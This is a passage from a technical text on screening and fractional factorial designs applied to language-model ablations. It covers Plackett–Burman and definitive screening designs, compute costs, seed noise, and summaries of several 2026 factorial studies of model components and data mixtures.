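### Screening many factors

Screening designs are for finding the few important factors among many candidates. Robin Plackett and Peter Burman developed one family during the Second World War, for work on an anti-aircraft proximity fuse, and published it in 1946. Their designs are available for many run counts that are multiples of four, whereas the fractional designs described so far need a power of two. The best-known design tests up to 11 factors in 12 runs.

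Its first row is + + − + + + − − − + −. Each of the next ten rows shifts the previous one by one place, moving the last sign to the front, and the twelfth row is all minus signs. Every column has six pluses and six minuses. Among the six runs with a plus for one factor, every other factor has three pluses and three minuses, so one factor's main effect does not bias the estimate of another's.

In the 12-run design, the contrast for a factor includes plus or minus one third of every two-factor interaction among the other factors. With all 11 columns in use, that is 45 interactions. Box and Bisgaard (1992), in *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?*, call it risky to assume that only main effects matter. They also point out that any three of the 11 columns contain all eight combinations of three factors, with four repeated, which makes the design more useful than its aliases suggest.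 In an industrial experiment on ten possible causes of surface defects in car instrument panels, three factors stood out. The same 12 runs could then serve as a full factorial in those three and estimate their interactions, provided that the other seven factors had no effect.

If there are fewer than 11 factors, some columns have no factor. *Plackett−Burman design*, an entry in the glossary of the international chemistry union IUPAC, describes using these dummy factors to estimate measurement noise. This works only if interactions are small, because a dummy column also includes a third of each interaction. Strong interactions therefore inflate the noise estimate and can hide real effects.

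Definitive screening designs protect the main effects better. *A Class of Three-Level Designs for Definitive Screening* (Jones and Nachtsheim, 2011) introduced them for numerical factors with a low, a middle and a high setting. A design for k factors has k mirrored pairs of runs and one central run with every factor at its middle setting, which makes 2k + 1 runs in total, or 13 for six factors. In each pair, one factor stays at its middle setting while the others take opposite extremes in the two runs. As in a fold-over, the mirroring keeps two-factor interactions from biasing the estimates of the main effects. The middle settings also let a researcher identify factors with curved effects, such as a learning rate that works best between the two extremes.

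These advantages come with a small loss of precision. For six factors, the standard errors of the main effects are 9.5% larger than in a 12-run Plackett–Burman design with one added central run. But 13 runs are too few to estimate all six main effects, six curvatures and 15 interactions, so the analysis must assume that most of these effects are zero. Two-factor interactions are also partly confounded with one another and with the curvatures. Jones and Nachtsheim calculated that, when a coefficient is as large as the noise in one run, the chance of detecting it is 82% for a main effect, 62% for a single interaction and 24% for a single curvature.

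They also simulated an experiment in which four of the six factors mattered, with one interaction and one curvature. A stepwise search that included an interaction only together with both its main effects found the four correct factors but also included a curvature that did not exist. A search over all models with up to ten terms missed the weakest factor. When several interactions and curvatures are active, different models can fit the results equally well, and only further runs can distinguish them. An on/off ablation has no middle setting, so the original design suits numerical choices, such as how strict a data filter is, better than removing a part.

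Supersaturated designs test more factors than there are runs. One construction, which Dennis Lin published in 1993, takes a Plackett–Burman design and keeps only the runs in which one chosen column has a plus. From the 12-run design, this leaves six runs for the ten other factors. Six results cannot determine an average and ten main effects, so each factor's contrast also includes plus or minus one third of every other main effect. If three factors each have an effect of 3 and their signs line up, a fourth factor that does nothing will also appear to have an effect of 3. The design is therefore useful only when very few factors matter, their effects are large compared with the noise, and interactions are negligible or can be ruled out in some other way.

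### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

Three principles justify leaving out most of the combinations. Effect sparsity holds that only a few of the possible effects are large. Hierarchy holds that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than interactions among three or more factors. Heredity holds that two factors rarely interact unless both have main effects (the strong form) or at least one does (the weak form).

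These are rules of thumb from experience. Box and Hunter argue that high-order interactions are often negligible when a result varies smoothly with numerical settings, or when the alternatives under test behave somewhat alike, as two solvents might. They consider it too strong to assume this in advance, and advise experimenters to "tentatively entertain the possibility of negligible interactions" and check it as results arrive.

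Their three-factor example is not sparse, since six of its seven effects differ from zero. The actual main effects are 3, 1 and −2. The half with I = ABC estimates them as 0, −2 and −4, so no factor appears to help. The half with I = −ABC estimates them as 6, 4 and 0, so no factor appears to do harm. A researcher who ran only one half could not tell from the data that the other half would give different estimates.

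Hierarchy is doubtful when parts are redundant or work only in combination, and developers often build such systems. In the redundant system of the previous section, with scores of 50, 60, 60 and 60, both main effects are 5 and the interaction on the same scale is −5. When two parts are fully redundant, their interaction is always as large in magnitude as their main effects.

Now suppose three parts raise the score by 8 points, but only when all three are on. All seven effects then equal 2, including the three-factor interaction. The half fraction that contains the full system gives each part a main effect of 4, twice its true size. The other half has no configuration with all three parts on, so its four configurations all score the same and every estimated effect is zero.

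A failure of heredity is harder to notice. Suppose two parts of a system can each use an old or a new data format, and the system works well only when the formats match. The scores might be 60 with both old, 50 with only one new, and 60 with both new. Both main effects are zero, but the interaction is 10. An experimenter who screens factors by their main effects would discard both. Even with data from all four combinations, a model search that requires strong heredity would exclude the interaction unless noise made both main effects look real.

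## What these designs cost at modern compute scales

A design with 16 or 32 runs is affordable for a small language model but too expensive for the largest ones. The budget also limits how small an interaction the experiment can detect and affects whether its results apply to the model a developer finally trains.

### The price of 16 and 32 runs

The compute needed to train a transformer is roughly

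C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where C counts additions and multiplications. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to change the parameters takes about four more. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network. For these, the formula counts only the parameters in use.

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train their largest models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The table below uses 10^26 for a frontier run.

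Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for converting operations into money. It divides the operations by the chip's peak speed and by its utilization, the share of that speed that training achieves, and multiplies the resulting time by the rental price. They assume Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, a utilization of 15% to 35% in pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. With 25% and $2, the costs are:

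| Scale | One run | 16 runs | 32 runs | GPU-hours for 32 runs | Price of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, 300 million tokens | 9 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 3 | $6 |
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 3.8 × 10^21 | 4,300 | $8,600 |
| Frontier run | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 3.6 billion | $7.2 billion |

Small models use a large chip less efficiently, but even at a fifth of the assumed utilization, one GPU would finish the 32 small runs within a day. At this scale a researcher can run a full factorial in five factors, or a half fraction with two seeds per configuration, as in Sengupta's (2026) five-factor study, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*. A full factorial in ten factors has 1,024 runs and still takes less compute than a single run of the billion-parameter model. Fostiropoulos and Itti (2023)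 used even smaller models in *ABLATOR*, where they evaluated 2,337 transformers for tabular data in one set of ablations.

At a billion parameters, the full ten-factor factorial would cost about $280,000. Many university groups could afford 32 runs, so fractional designs are the natural choice. For a frontier developer, the expense would be negligible, since 32 such runs use about 0.004% of the compute of one frontier run.

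Factorial designs are too expensive at the frontier. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Running each of those 16 times would have cost $8 billion. Final runs were also a minority of the spending at two smaller Chinese companies, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Most of the money went to other work, including smaller-scale experiments, where a factorial design could be affordable. A tenth of the compute of a frontier run, divided among 16 configurations, gives each one about 6 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

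All these prices leave out tuning. If every configuration needs its own search over five learning rates, 16 runs become 80.

### Why interactions need more runs

Suppose that two factors share a balanced design of N runs, a quarter of them in each of the four configurations, and that seed noise has a standard deviation of σ. A main effect then has the variance of 4σ²/N given earlier, so its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is 2σ/√N. An interaction is a difference between two differences, and each of its four averages comes from only N/4 runs, so its standard error is

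√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

which is twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio of signal to noise is four times lower. The standard error falls with the square root of N, so reaching the same ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many runs.

The statistician Andrew Gelman explained in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) that an interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times the sample size to estimate. A 2023 post with the same title explains each step. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance. Yates's convention of halving the interaction gives both estimates the same standard error, but doesn't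 help because it also halves the quantity to detect.

Gelman assumes that an interaction is half the size of the main effect, which he considers a reasonable default for psychology and medicine. A treatment that gains 25 points in one group and 15 in another fits this assumption, because the gains average 20 and differ by 10. With gains of 30 and 10, the interaction equals the main effect and takes 4 times as many runs to estimate as the main effect. With gains of 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the main effect and takes no more runs than the main effect. Two fully redundant parts fit the last case, since each helps only when the other is absent.

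Sign reversals are even easier to notice. If a factor's effects in the two settings, a and b, have opposite signs, the interaction a − b is always more than twice the main effect in magnitude. But confirming the reversal is harder, because both a and b must differ clearly from zero, and each has a standard error of 2√2σ/√N. The factor of 16 therefore applies to mild interactions, where a part helps in every setting but somewhat less in some.

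For a numerical example, take a seed noise of 0.004 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. One change to the training recipe lowers the loss by 0.010 nats without a second change and by 0.006 with it. Its main effect is 0.008 and the interaction is 0.004. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true effect must be 2.8 times its standard error, which requires

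N = (2.8 × 2 × 0.004 / 0.008)² ≈ 8 runs for the main effect

N = (2.8 × 4 × 0.004 / 0.004)² ≈ 125 runs for the interaction

With only 8 runs, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 0.0057 and must exceed 0.011, almost three times the true value, to count as significant. These figures apply when the noise level is already known. An experimenter who must estimate it from the same few runs will need more runs.

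Rounding 125 runs up to 128 allows a balanced design, such as eight seeds for each of the 16 configurations in a five-factor half fraction. The same runs also estimate the other nine pairwise interactions with equal precision. They would take about 13 GPU-hours at the smallest scale in the table and cost about $35,000 at a billion parameters.

### Measured seed noise

Several recent pretraining studies repeated the same configuration to measure its noise. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports training a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a larger model on much less text, and *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports five runs of a tiny model with the data order fixed. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports three runs on separate samples of a billion tokens, each repeated many times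 during training.

| Study | Parameters | Training text | Standard deviation of the loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three-Phase Transformer* | 5.5 million | 20,000 steps | 0.003 |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million | 6 billion tokens | 0.0027 |
| Sengupta | 51 million | 300 million tokens | 0.0036 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | 200 million tokens | 0.0082 |
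| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | 1 billion tokens, repeated | 0.0002 to 0.0032 |

The value in the first row is converted from perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The five runs averaged a perplexity of 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046, and 0.046/13.85 is about 0.003.

A larger model can be noisier than a smaller one. The 300-million-parameter model is noisier than the 50-million-parameter one, which was trained on 30 times as much text. Very short runs can be noisier still. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) describes a full factorial of three recipe changes on a Mac mini, with 26 runs of five minutes each. The unchanged recipe completed only 20 training steps, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.038 bits per byte, or about 0.1 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. Two of the changes had effects roughly three and nine times the noise, which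 were still large enough to detect. But the number of runs needed to detect a given effect grows with the square of the noise, so a researcher looking for a gain of 0.01 nats would save no compute by cutting the runs this short.

The noise can also differ between configurations of the same model. In the repeated-data study it was 0.0002 nats at batch size 32 and 0.0032 at 256, although three runs are too few to measure either value well. Even with five runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. An experiment could therefore need eight times as many runs as its designer planned.

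Many studies don't repeat runs at all. *SPICE* (2026), which presents a method for distributed pretraining, used one seed per configuration and used the compute for tuning instead. As a rough guide to the noise, it cites a related study in which models with 134 million parameters had standard deviations of up to 0.011. When repeats would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies among the last few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) of a single run. This needs no extra training, but it can miss part of the seed noise, because two runs may each settle smoothly at different scores.

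### Pairing runs by seed

Giving both versions the same seed often reduces the noise in a comparison. Effects of the initial parameters or batch order that are the same in both runs cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. If each result has variance σ² and the two have correlation ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for independent runs.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models trained on an artificial bracket language before ordinary text with models trained on text alone, paired by seed. Across three seeds, the text-only models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points on a set of tests, and the gains from the bracket language were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. With that much noise, differences between independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.36 points, compared with 0.12 for the paired differences.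 If three seeds are a fair guide, an unpaired comparison would need about nine times as many runs for the same precision. Pairing worked less well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, where the paired differences ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, leaving the sign of the effect uncertain.

In a factorial design, the experimenter runs every configuration with each seed and treats each seed as a block. Each block gives its own estimate of every effect, and the spread among these estimates shows the remaining noise. The Mac mini experiment used this method. But three seeds give only three estimates of each effect, so the confidence intervals are wide.

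Pairing helps only if the two runs stay correlated, and training can amplify small differences between them. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation was 0.0082 nats when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the parameters did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources added independently, varying both would have given about 0.0105, but either one alone produced nearly as much variation as both together. Holding the data order fixed while the initial parameters vary removes only about 14% of the variance. A change to the recipe may likewise be enough to make two runs with the same seed diverge, so an experimenter should check the correlation before relying on it.

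Two runs with the same seed can also start with different parameters. A program draws the initial values from one sequence of pseudo-random numbers, filling one tensor (a block of parameters, such as one layer's weights) at a time. If an ablation removes a component, the program draws fewer numbers for that layer, and the tensors that follow receive different values.

This happened in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a report on an automated research system that trained small language models. One experiment removed the attention terms that depend on word position and tested whether this changed the benefit of training on compact restatements instead of exact repetitions. Although both architectures used the same seed, 53 of their 140 shared tensors started with different values. The estimated interaction between architecture and data was −0.69. After the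 system copied the shared parameters from one model to the other, the estimate became +0.07, with an interval that included zero. The architecture without the position terms still performed worse overall, so the mismatch in starting values affected the interaction estimate but not the conclusion that those terms were useful.

Different starting values add ordinary seed noise, which would not bias an average over many seeds. But an experimenter who believes pairing has removed this noise may rely on too few runs. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the tensors' names, shapes and starting values, then copying the shared tensors. The batches need a similar check, which Sengupta made by comparing fingerprints of the first batch in each run.

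### Model size as a factor

Developers can run these designs in full only on models far smaller than the one they will ship. The results carry over only if the effects don't interact strongly with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that many improvements have small or even negative benefits at small scale and larger ones as compute grows. In his illustration, which uses invented numbers, a mixture of experts is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. An experimenter working with a billion parameters, near 10^20 operations, could easily discard it. Other gains, such as those from some optimizers, shrink with scale.

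Model size can be a factor in the design. With five parts, A to E, and size as a sixth factor, F, the half fraction with I = ABCDEF has 32 runs, 16 at each size. If the sizes are those in the first two rows of the cost table, the 16 small runs add less than 0.1% to the cost of the 16 large ones. The design shows whether each part's effect changes with size, because those interactions are aliased only with four-factor ones. A change with size in the interaction between A and B is a three-factor interaction, ABF, which is aliased with CDE.

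Whether a change interacts with model size can depend on the unit of measurement. A change that always saves the same fraction of compute will lower the loss by less on a larger model, because loss falls more slowly with compute at that scale. The change therefore interacts with size if the experimenter measures loss, but not if they measure compute saved.

Testing two sizes also shows only the direction of a trend. The larger model in this design takes about 1,300 times the compute of the smaller, and a frontier run takes about 800,000 times the compute of the larger. A developer who relies on the result at the frontier is therefore extrapolating across a much wider range of compute than the experiment covered.

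### Leave-one-out at 16,000 GPU-hours a run

The largest published ablation programmes have mostly avoided factorial designs. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by rewarding its correct answers. They used Nvidia GB200 chips, which are faster than the H800s in the cost table. Most experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

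The researchers first varied one design choice at a time on a baseline recipe, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested it by leave-one-out, reverting one choice at a time to its baseline setting and using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Finally, they trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours.

To compare recipes across budgets, they fitted a curve to each run's pass rate R, the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed:

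R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the initial pass rate and A the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Fitting this curve treats the training budget as a factor within each run, which matters because rankings can change as compute increases. For example, small batches looked better early on but reached a lower ceiling. In the leave-one-out runs, a curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 8,000. This supports extrapolating over one doubling of compute on a model of the same size.

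The programme includes both add-one-in and leave-one-out results, which together reveal interactions that neither would show alone. One choice it tested was calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic. The system runs one copy of the model to generate answers and another to learn from them, and rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly. The 32-bit calculation reduces this mismatch. Adding it to the baseline raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from the full recipe made little difference. Three repeats of ScaleRL put the error margin of a ceiling at ±0.02, so seed noise of that size can't explain the gap between the two results. Part of the gap could still come from the shorter runs in the first stage.

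The loss function followed the same pattern. Replacing the DAPO loss with CISPO raised the ceiling substantially on the baseline, but in the full recipe the two reached similar ceilings. CISPO was still more efficient, with a B of 2.01 compared with 1.77 for DAPO. Khatri and colleagues explain that 32-bit precision brings large gains with DAPO-style losses because it reduces numerical instability. If this is right, the new loss and the precision fix are partly redundant, and leave-one-out understates the value of both. Testing this would require a run with both choices reverted, which leave-one-out doesn't include and which would take another 16,000 GPU-hours.

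The researchers kept both choices, arguing that a part that looks redundant in one setting can be decisive in another. They checked this for the precision fix with a leave-one-out run on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, where the fix did help. Scout differs from the first model in both size and architecture, so the run doesn't show which difference matters.

A fractional design would have required a lot of compute, but it was possible. ScaleRL combines eight choices, so leave-one-out takes nine runs, or 144,000 GPU-hours at 16,000 each. The 16-run fold-over described earlier for seven factors can fit an eighth, switched on in the first eight runs and off in the rest. It would take 256,000 GPU-hours with runs of the same length, or 64,000 with runs as long as the first stage. This design would estimate all eight main effects without confounding from pairwise interactions,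 but it could only narrow each interaction down to a group of four pairs.

Instability may be the greater obstacle. Khatri and colleagues kept their first stage short because some of the options they tested became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. A leave-one-out run contains at most one weaker choice, whereas a balanced design uses the weaker setting of each choice in half of the runs, usually together with several others. If a run fails partway, it has no final score, and the effects of the different choices can no longer be estimated fully independently of one another.

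## Factorial experiments on language models and what they found

Several research groups ran factorial experiments on language models in 2026, using small models or pipelines that took little enough compute to test in many combinations. Their results range from nearly additive gains to a component that is almost useless without its partner.

### Five changes to a 51-million-parameter model

Sengupta asked whether five published improvements still help when a developer combines them. The baseline is an eight-layer transformer trained on 300 million tokens of web text, and each change can be on or off:

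- Experts (E) turn most feed-forward blocks into mixtures of experts. The number of parameters in use stays about the same, but the total triples to 161 million.
- Muon (M) is an optimizer that replaces the standard one, AdamW, for the main weight matrices.
- The hybrid (H) replaces attention in six layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size running memory of the text.
- Extra normalization (S) rescales the output of each sub-layer as well as its input.
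- The gate (G) multiplies the output of attention by learned numbers between 0 and 1. Narrower feed-forward layers pay for its parameters.

Sengupta ran the half fraction with I = GMSEH, using two seeds for each combination. This fraction contains the 16 combinations with an odd number of changes on, so it excludes the bare baseline. The table gives each main effect in nats, and negative numbers mean a lower loss. The last two columns give each change's predicted effect in the two extreme contexts, calculated from the main effects and pairwise contrasts. Sengupta did not publish these predictions, which assume that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

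| Change | Main effect | Predicted, others off | Predicted, others on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | −0.0983 | −0.072 | −0.125 |
| Muon | −0.0506 | −0.065 | −0.036 |
| Hybrid | −0.0365 | −0.053 | −0.020 |
| Normalization | −0.0194 | −0.006 | −0.033 |
| Gate | +0.0018 | +0.001 | +0.003 |

Of the 16 configurations, the one with all five changes had the lowest loss with both seeds. Six of the ten pairwise contrasts exceeded 0.0043 in absolute value, the 95% margin after allowing for 15 comparisons. The largest were Muon with the hybrid (+0.0122), Muon with the gate (+0.0116) and normalization with experts (−0.0111). A contrast is half the interaction, so a contrast of 0.012 means that making one change alters the benefit of the other by about 0.024 nats. For example, the hybrid lowers the loss by 0.049 with AdamW but by only 0.024 with Muon.

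Averaged over the other changes, the gate lowers the loss by 0.010 with AdamW but raises it by 0.013 with Muon. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.002, and results are consistent across the two seeds. But the design cannot separate the Muon–gate interaction from a three-way interaction among normalization, experts and the hybrid, so attributing the reversal to the optimizer also assumes that the three-way interaction is small.

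Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine, because the largest pairwise contrast plus its margin is about 0.017 nats, below a practical bound of 0.02. Because that bound applies to contrasts, it would allow one change to alter another's benefit by 0.04 nats, twice the average gain from normalization. The conclusion therefore fits the experts better than the smaller changes, and Sengupta also warns that the interactions matter when a developer compares modest refinements.

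### Estimating noise without repeated runs

With only one seed, this design provides no separate estimate of the noise, so Sengupta first used a method that the statistician Russell Lenth published in 1989. The method assumes that most true effects are zero, so a typical contrast reflects only noise.

The method estimates the standard error of a contrast as 1.5 times the median size of the contrasts, because the median size of a normal error is about two thirds of its standard deviation. It then discards every contrast larger than 2.5 times this estimate and repeats the calculation on the rest. For Sengupta's first seed, the median is 0.0094 and the cut-off is 0.035, which removes experts, Muon and the hybrid. The other twelve contrasts have a median of 0.0068, so the estimated standard error is 0.0102. A contrast from 16 runs has half the standard deviation of a single run, so the estimated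 seed noise is about 0.020 nats.

Sengupta pooled five runs of the hybrid-only configuration with the differences between seeds in the other 15 configurations, which gave a noise estimate of 0.0036. Lenth's method, which estimates noise from the median contrast, had overestimated it almost sixfold. Ten of the 15 effects were distinguishable from zero, so the median contrast was mostly signal. With the inflated estimate, only the three largest effects stood out, and a developer might have dismissed normalization and every interaction as noise.

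### The gate on its own

Adding the gate alone to the bare baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats with the first seed, although its main effect is +0.0018. Interactions with the other four changes could in principle explain the difference. To predict the gate's effect with everything else off, subtract its four pairwise contrasts (with Muon, normalization, experts and the hybrid) from its main effect:

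0.0018 − (0.0116 − 0.0052 − 0.0068 + 0.0012) = +0.0010

This calculation is not in Sengupta's paper. Leaving out Muon favours the gate, but leaving out normalization and experts cancels that advantage. The first seed alone gives +0.0007, so the pairwise terms leave a gap of about 0.020 nats.

The gap must come entirely from the prediction for the baseline, which the design omits, because the 16 fitted terms reproduce all 16 results exactly, including the gate-only run. The actual baseline was about 0.020 nats worse than predicted, so any other change added alone would also look about 0.020 nats better than the table predicts.

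Noise probably doesn't explain the gap. The baseline result and its prediction from one seed each have a standard deviation of 0.0036, so the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.005, a quarter of the gap. But this assumes that the baseline is as noisy as the other configurations, and the comparison uses only one baseline run.

Higher-order interactions could also produce the gap, which equals the sum of the ten three-way terms, minus the sum of the five four-way terms, plus the five-way term. If all 16 contributions had the same sign, 0.0012 nats each would be enough. One pattern that fits is an extra loss of 0.020 nats in the bare baseline that any one of the five changes removes, so it would not appear in the other 16 configurations.

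Running more seeds of the same configurations cannot test this, because of the aliasing. Running the missing half of the design would, and it would cost a few dollars at this scale. Until someone does that, the evidence does not support adding the gate to a model that already has other improvements. It also doesn't show that removing the gate from the full system would help, because Sengupta did not train that version.

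### Attention and memory in a 120-cell sweep

Akbar (2026), in *ATMA*, found a much stronger interaction while searching for a model that can handle long texts. Akbar trained a model for each of the 120 combinations of three attention types, five regularizers (penalties on the model's internal representations), and three on/off choices. One on/off choice was whether to include a recurrent memory, which carries a compressed summary of earlier text alongside attention. Each model had about 370 million parameters and trained on about a billion tokens. The sweep took roughly as much compute as two of the billion-parameter runs in the earlier cost table.

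The attention types differ in how they treat position and matching. RoPE, the usual choice, encodes the distance between tokens, while NoPE encodes no position at all. Akbar's own Polar Attention represents what matched separately from how much matched. The models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, then had to retrieve a value hidden in a text of about 64,000 tokens. Averaging the published results over the 20 combinations of the other factors gives:

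| Attention | Loss, no memory | Loss, memory | Retrieval, no memory | Retrieval, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar | 3.343 | 3.180 | 2.5% | 50.3% |
| NoPE | 3.216 | 3.146 | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| RoPE | 3.162 | 3.154 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A developer who compared attention types without memory would reject Polar, which had the highest loss and almost no retrieval. Adding memory to a RoPE model did not improve retrieval and barely reduced loss. Only Polar with memory retrieved half of the hidden tokens, and memory improved Polar's retrieval in all 20 matched comparisons.

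RoPE scored zero in every cell of the retrieval test, so the test cannot show whether memory brought it any closer to success. The loss has no such floor, and adding memory reverses which method does better. RoPE has a lower loss than NoPE in all 20 matched comparisons without memory but a higher loss in all 20 with memory, where the average gap is only 0.008 nats. Perhaps the memory supplies information about word order that NoPE otherwise lacks.

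Akbar trained each cell once, so each cell's score is less reliable than these averages. The best Polar model scored 92.5%, while the four models that differed only in regularizer scored between 51.3% and 73.8%. Long-context results can be unstable. In a later comparison, three NoPE models finished training with losses within 0.004 nats of one another, but their losses on texts of 256,000 tokens were 10.77, 9.90 and 4.07.

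Akbar then trained the three attention types on almost ten times as much text. At 256,000 tokens, Polar retrieved 34.4% of the hidden tokens, compared with 0.6% for NoPE and none for RoPE. On ordinary short tasks, it scored about two points below NoPE.

### A learning-rate schedule and weight averaging

Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, predicted a sign reversal from theory and then tested for it. The learning rate usually falls toward the end of training. A higher minimum rate keeps the parameters moving, which allows further progress but leaves their final values noisier. Averaging recent checkpoints removes some of this noise, so it should make a higher minimum more attractive.

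They trained 286-million-parameter models with learning-rate floors of 5%, 10% and 15% of the peak, using five data orders. From each run they took two models, one with the final parameters and one that blends these with the average of the last eight checkpoints. Raising the floor from 5% to 15% made the final parameters worse by 0.0038 bits per byte but improved the blend by 0.0008. Both effects were statistically significant. The interaction is the difference between them, 0.0046 bits per byte, or about 0.013 nats per token if a token averages four bytes. With AdamW as the only optimizer, the interaction was a little over half as large but still positive in all five repetitions.

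Estimating an interaction usually takes more runs than estimating a main effect, but here it took fewer. The 95% margin was 0.0001 for the interaction and about 0.0008 for each separate effect of the floor. Comparing the two models from the same run removes nearly all of the run's noise, because both models share it. The second factor also required no extra training, because the researchers applied it to saved checkpoints. The same is true of any choice that a developer can make after training.

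### Data mixtures as mixture experiments

Developers also choose how much of the training text comes from each source, such as web pages, code or scientific papers. An ordinary factorial design does not fit this problem because, with a fixed token budget, the shares must sum to one, so raising one share means lowering at least one other.

Chemists and food scientists face the same constraint when they vary a recipe, and statisticians call such studies mixture experiments. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, applied the standard model for them, which Henry Scheffé introduced in 1958. If x_i is the share of source i, the expected loss is

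y = Σ β_i x_i + Σ β_ij x_i x_j

where the second sum covers every pair of sources. The formula has no constant term, because the shares sum to one and a constant c is the same as Σ c x_i. It needs no squared terms either, since x_i² equals x_i minus the products of x_i with all the other shares. Each β_i is the predicted loss for training on source i alone. A negative β_ij means that mixing two sources gives a lower loss than a weighted average of the two would suggest.

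Mao and Du fitted this model to public results from RegMix, an earlier project that trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of 17 sources. The four strongest pairwise terms combined Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, with arXiv papers (−2.62), biomedical articles from PubMed Central (−2.36), legal opinions (−2.31) and GitHub code (−2.24). These four sources look poor by their individual coefficients but become useful alongside web text. In a half-and-half mixture of web text and arXiv papers, the product of the shares is a quarter, so the fitted model predicts a loss about 0.66 below the average of the losses for the two alone.

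Mao and Du interpret the negative terms as complementarity between sources, but diminishing returns within a source could also make these terms negative. If each additional page of web text helps less than the one before, the loss contains a positive multiple of the square of web text's share. Rewriting that square in Scheffé's form adds an equal negative term for each pairing of web text with another source. Of the 63 pairwise terms the model retained, 51 were negative, as diminishing returns would predict. The differences between pairs are therefore better evidence of complementarity than the negative signs.

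On 64 mixtures used to train billion-parameter models, the additive model put 86% of pairs in the correct order. Adding pairwise terms raised this to 94%, so the additive model made about twice as many mistakes. Both were fitted only to results from the tiny language models. LightGBM, a flexible machine-learning method, reached 93%.

RegMix chose its mixtures at random. Mao and Du instead searched for an I-optimal design, which minimizes the average variance of the predictions over all possible mixtures. Let f(x) be the list of terms in the model for mixture x, Z the table of these terms for the chosen runs, and W the integral of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over all mixtures. The search minimizes

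log trace[(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ W]

Nobody knows before the experiment whether the pairwise terms matter, so they averaged this criterion over the additive and pairwise models. The resulting design consists mostly of single sources and half-and-half pairs.

To test their optimal designs, Mao and Du treated their fitted model as the truth, simulated noisy results and refitted the model 1,000 times for each design size. With roughly 350 runs, the optimal designs ranked the billion-parameter mixtures as well as the original 512 runs did, and Mao and Du put the saving at about 25%. The simulation favours their method because the assumed truth has exactly the form for which the designs were optimised. A model trained only on legal opinions may not follow a curve fitted to broad mixtures, so the saving still needs to be tested with real training runs.

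### Ablations of coding agents and retrieval pipelines

Factorial designs also work for systems built around a finished model, where a run means completing a set of tasks. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four additions to an agent that writes input files for scientific software. The additions were a search tool for the documentation, a cheat sheet in the prompt, an optional file checker, and a compulsory check that stops the agent from finishing with invalid files. The researchers ran a half fraction, which is eight of the 16 possible configurations.

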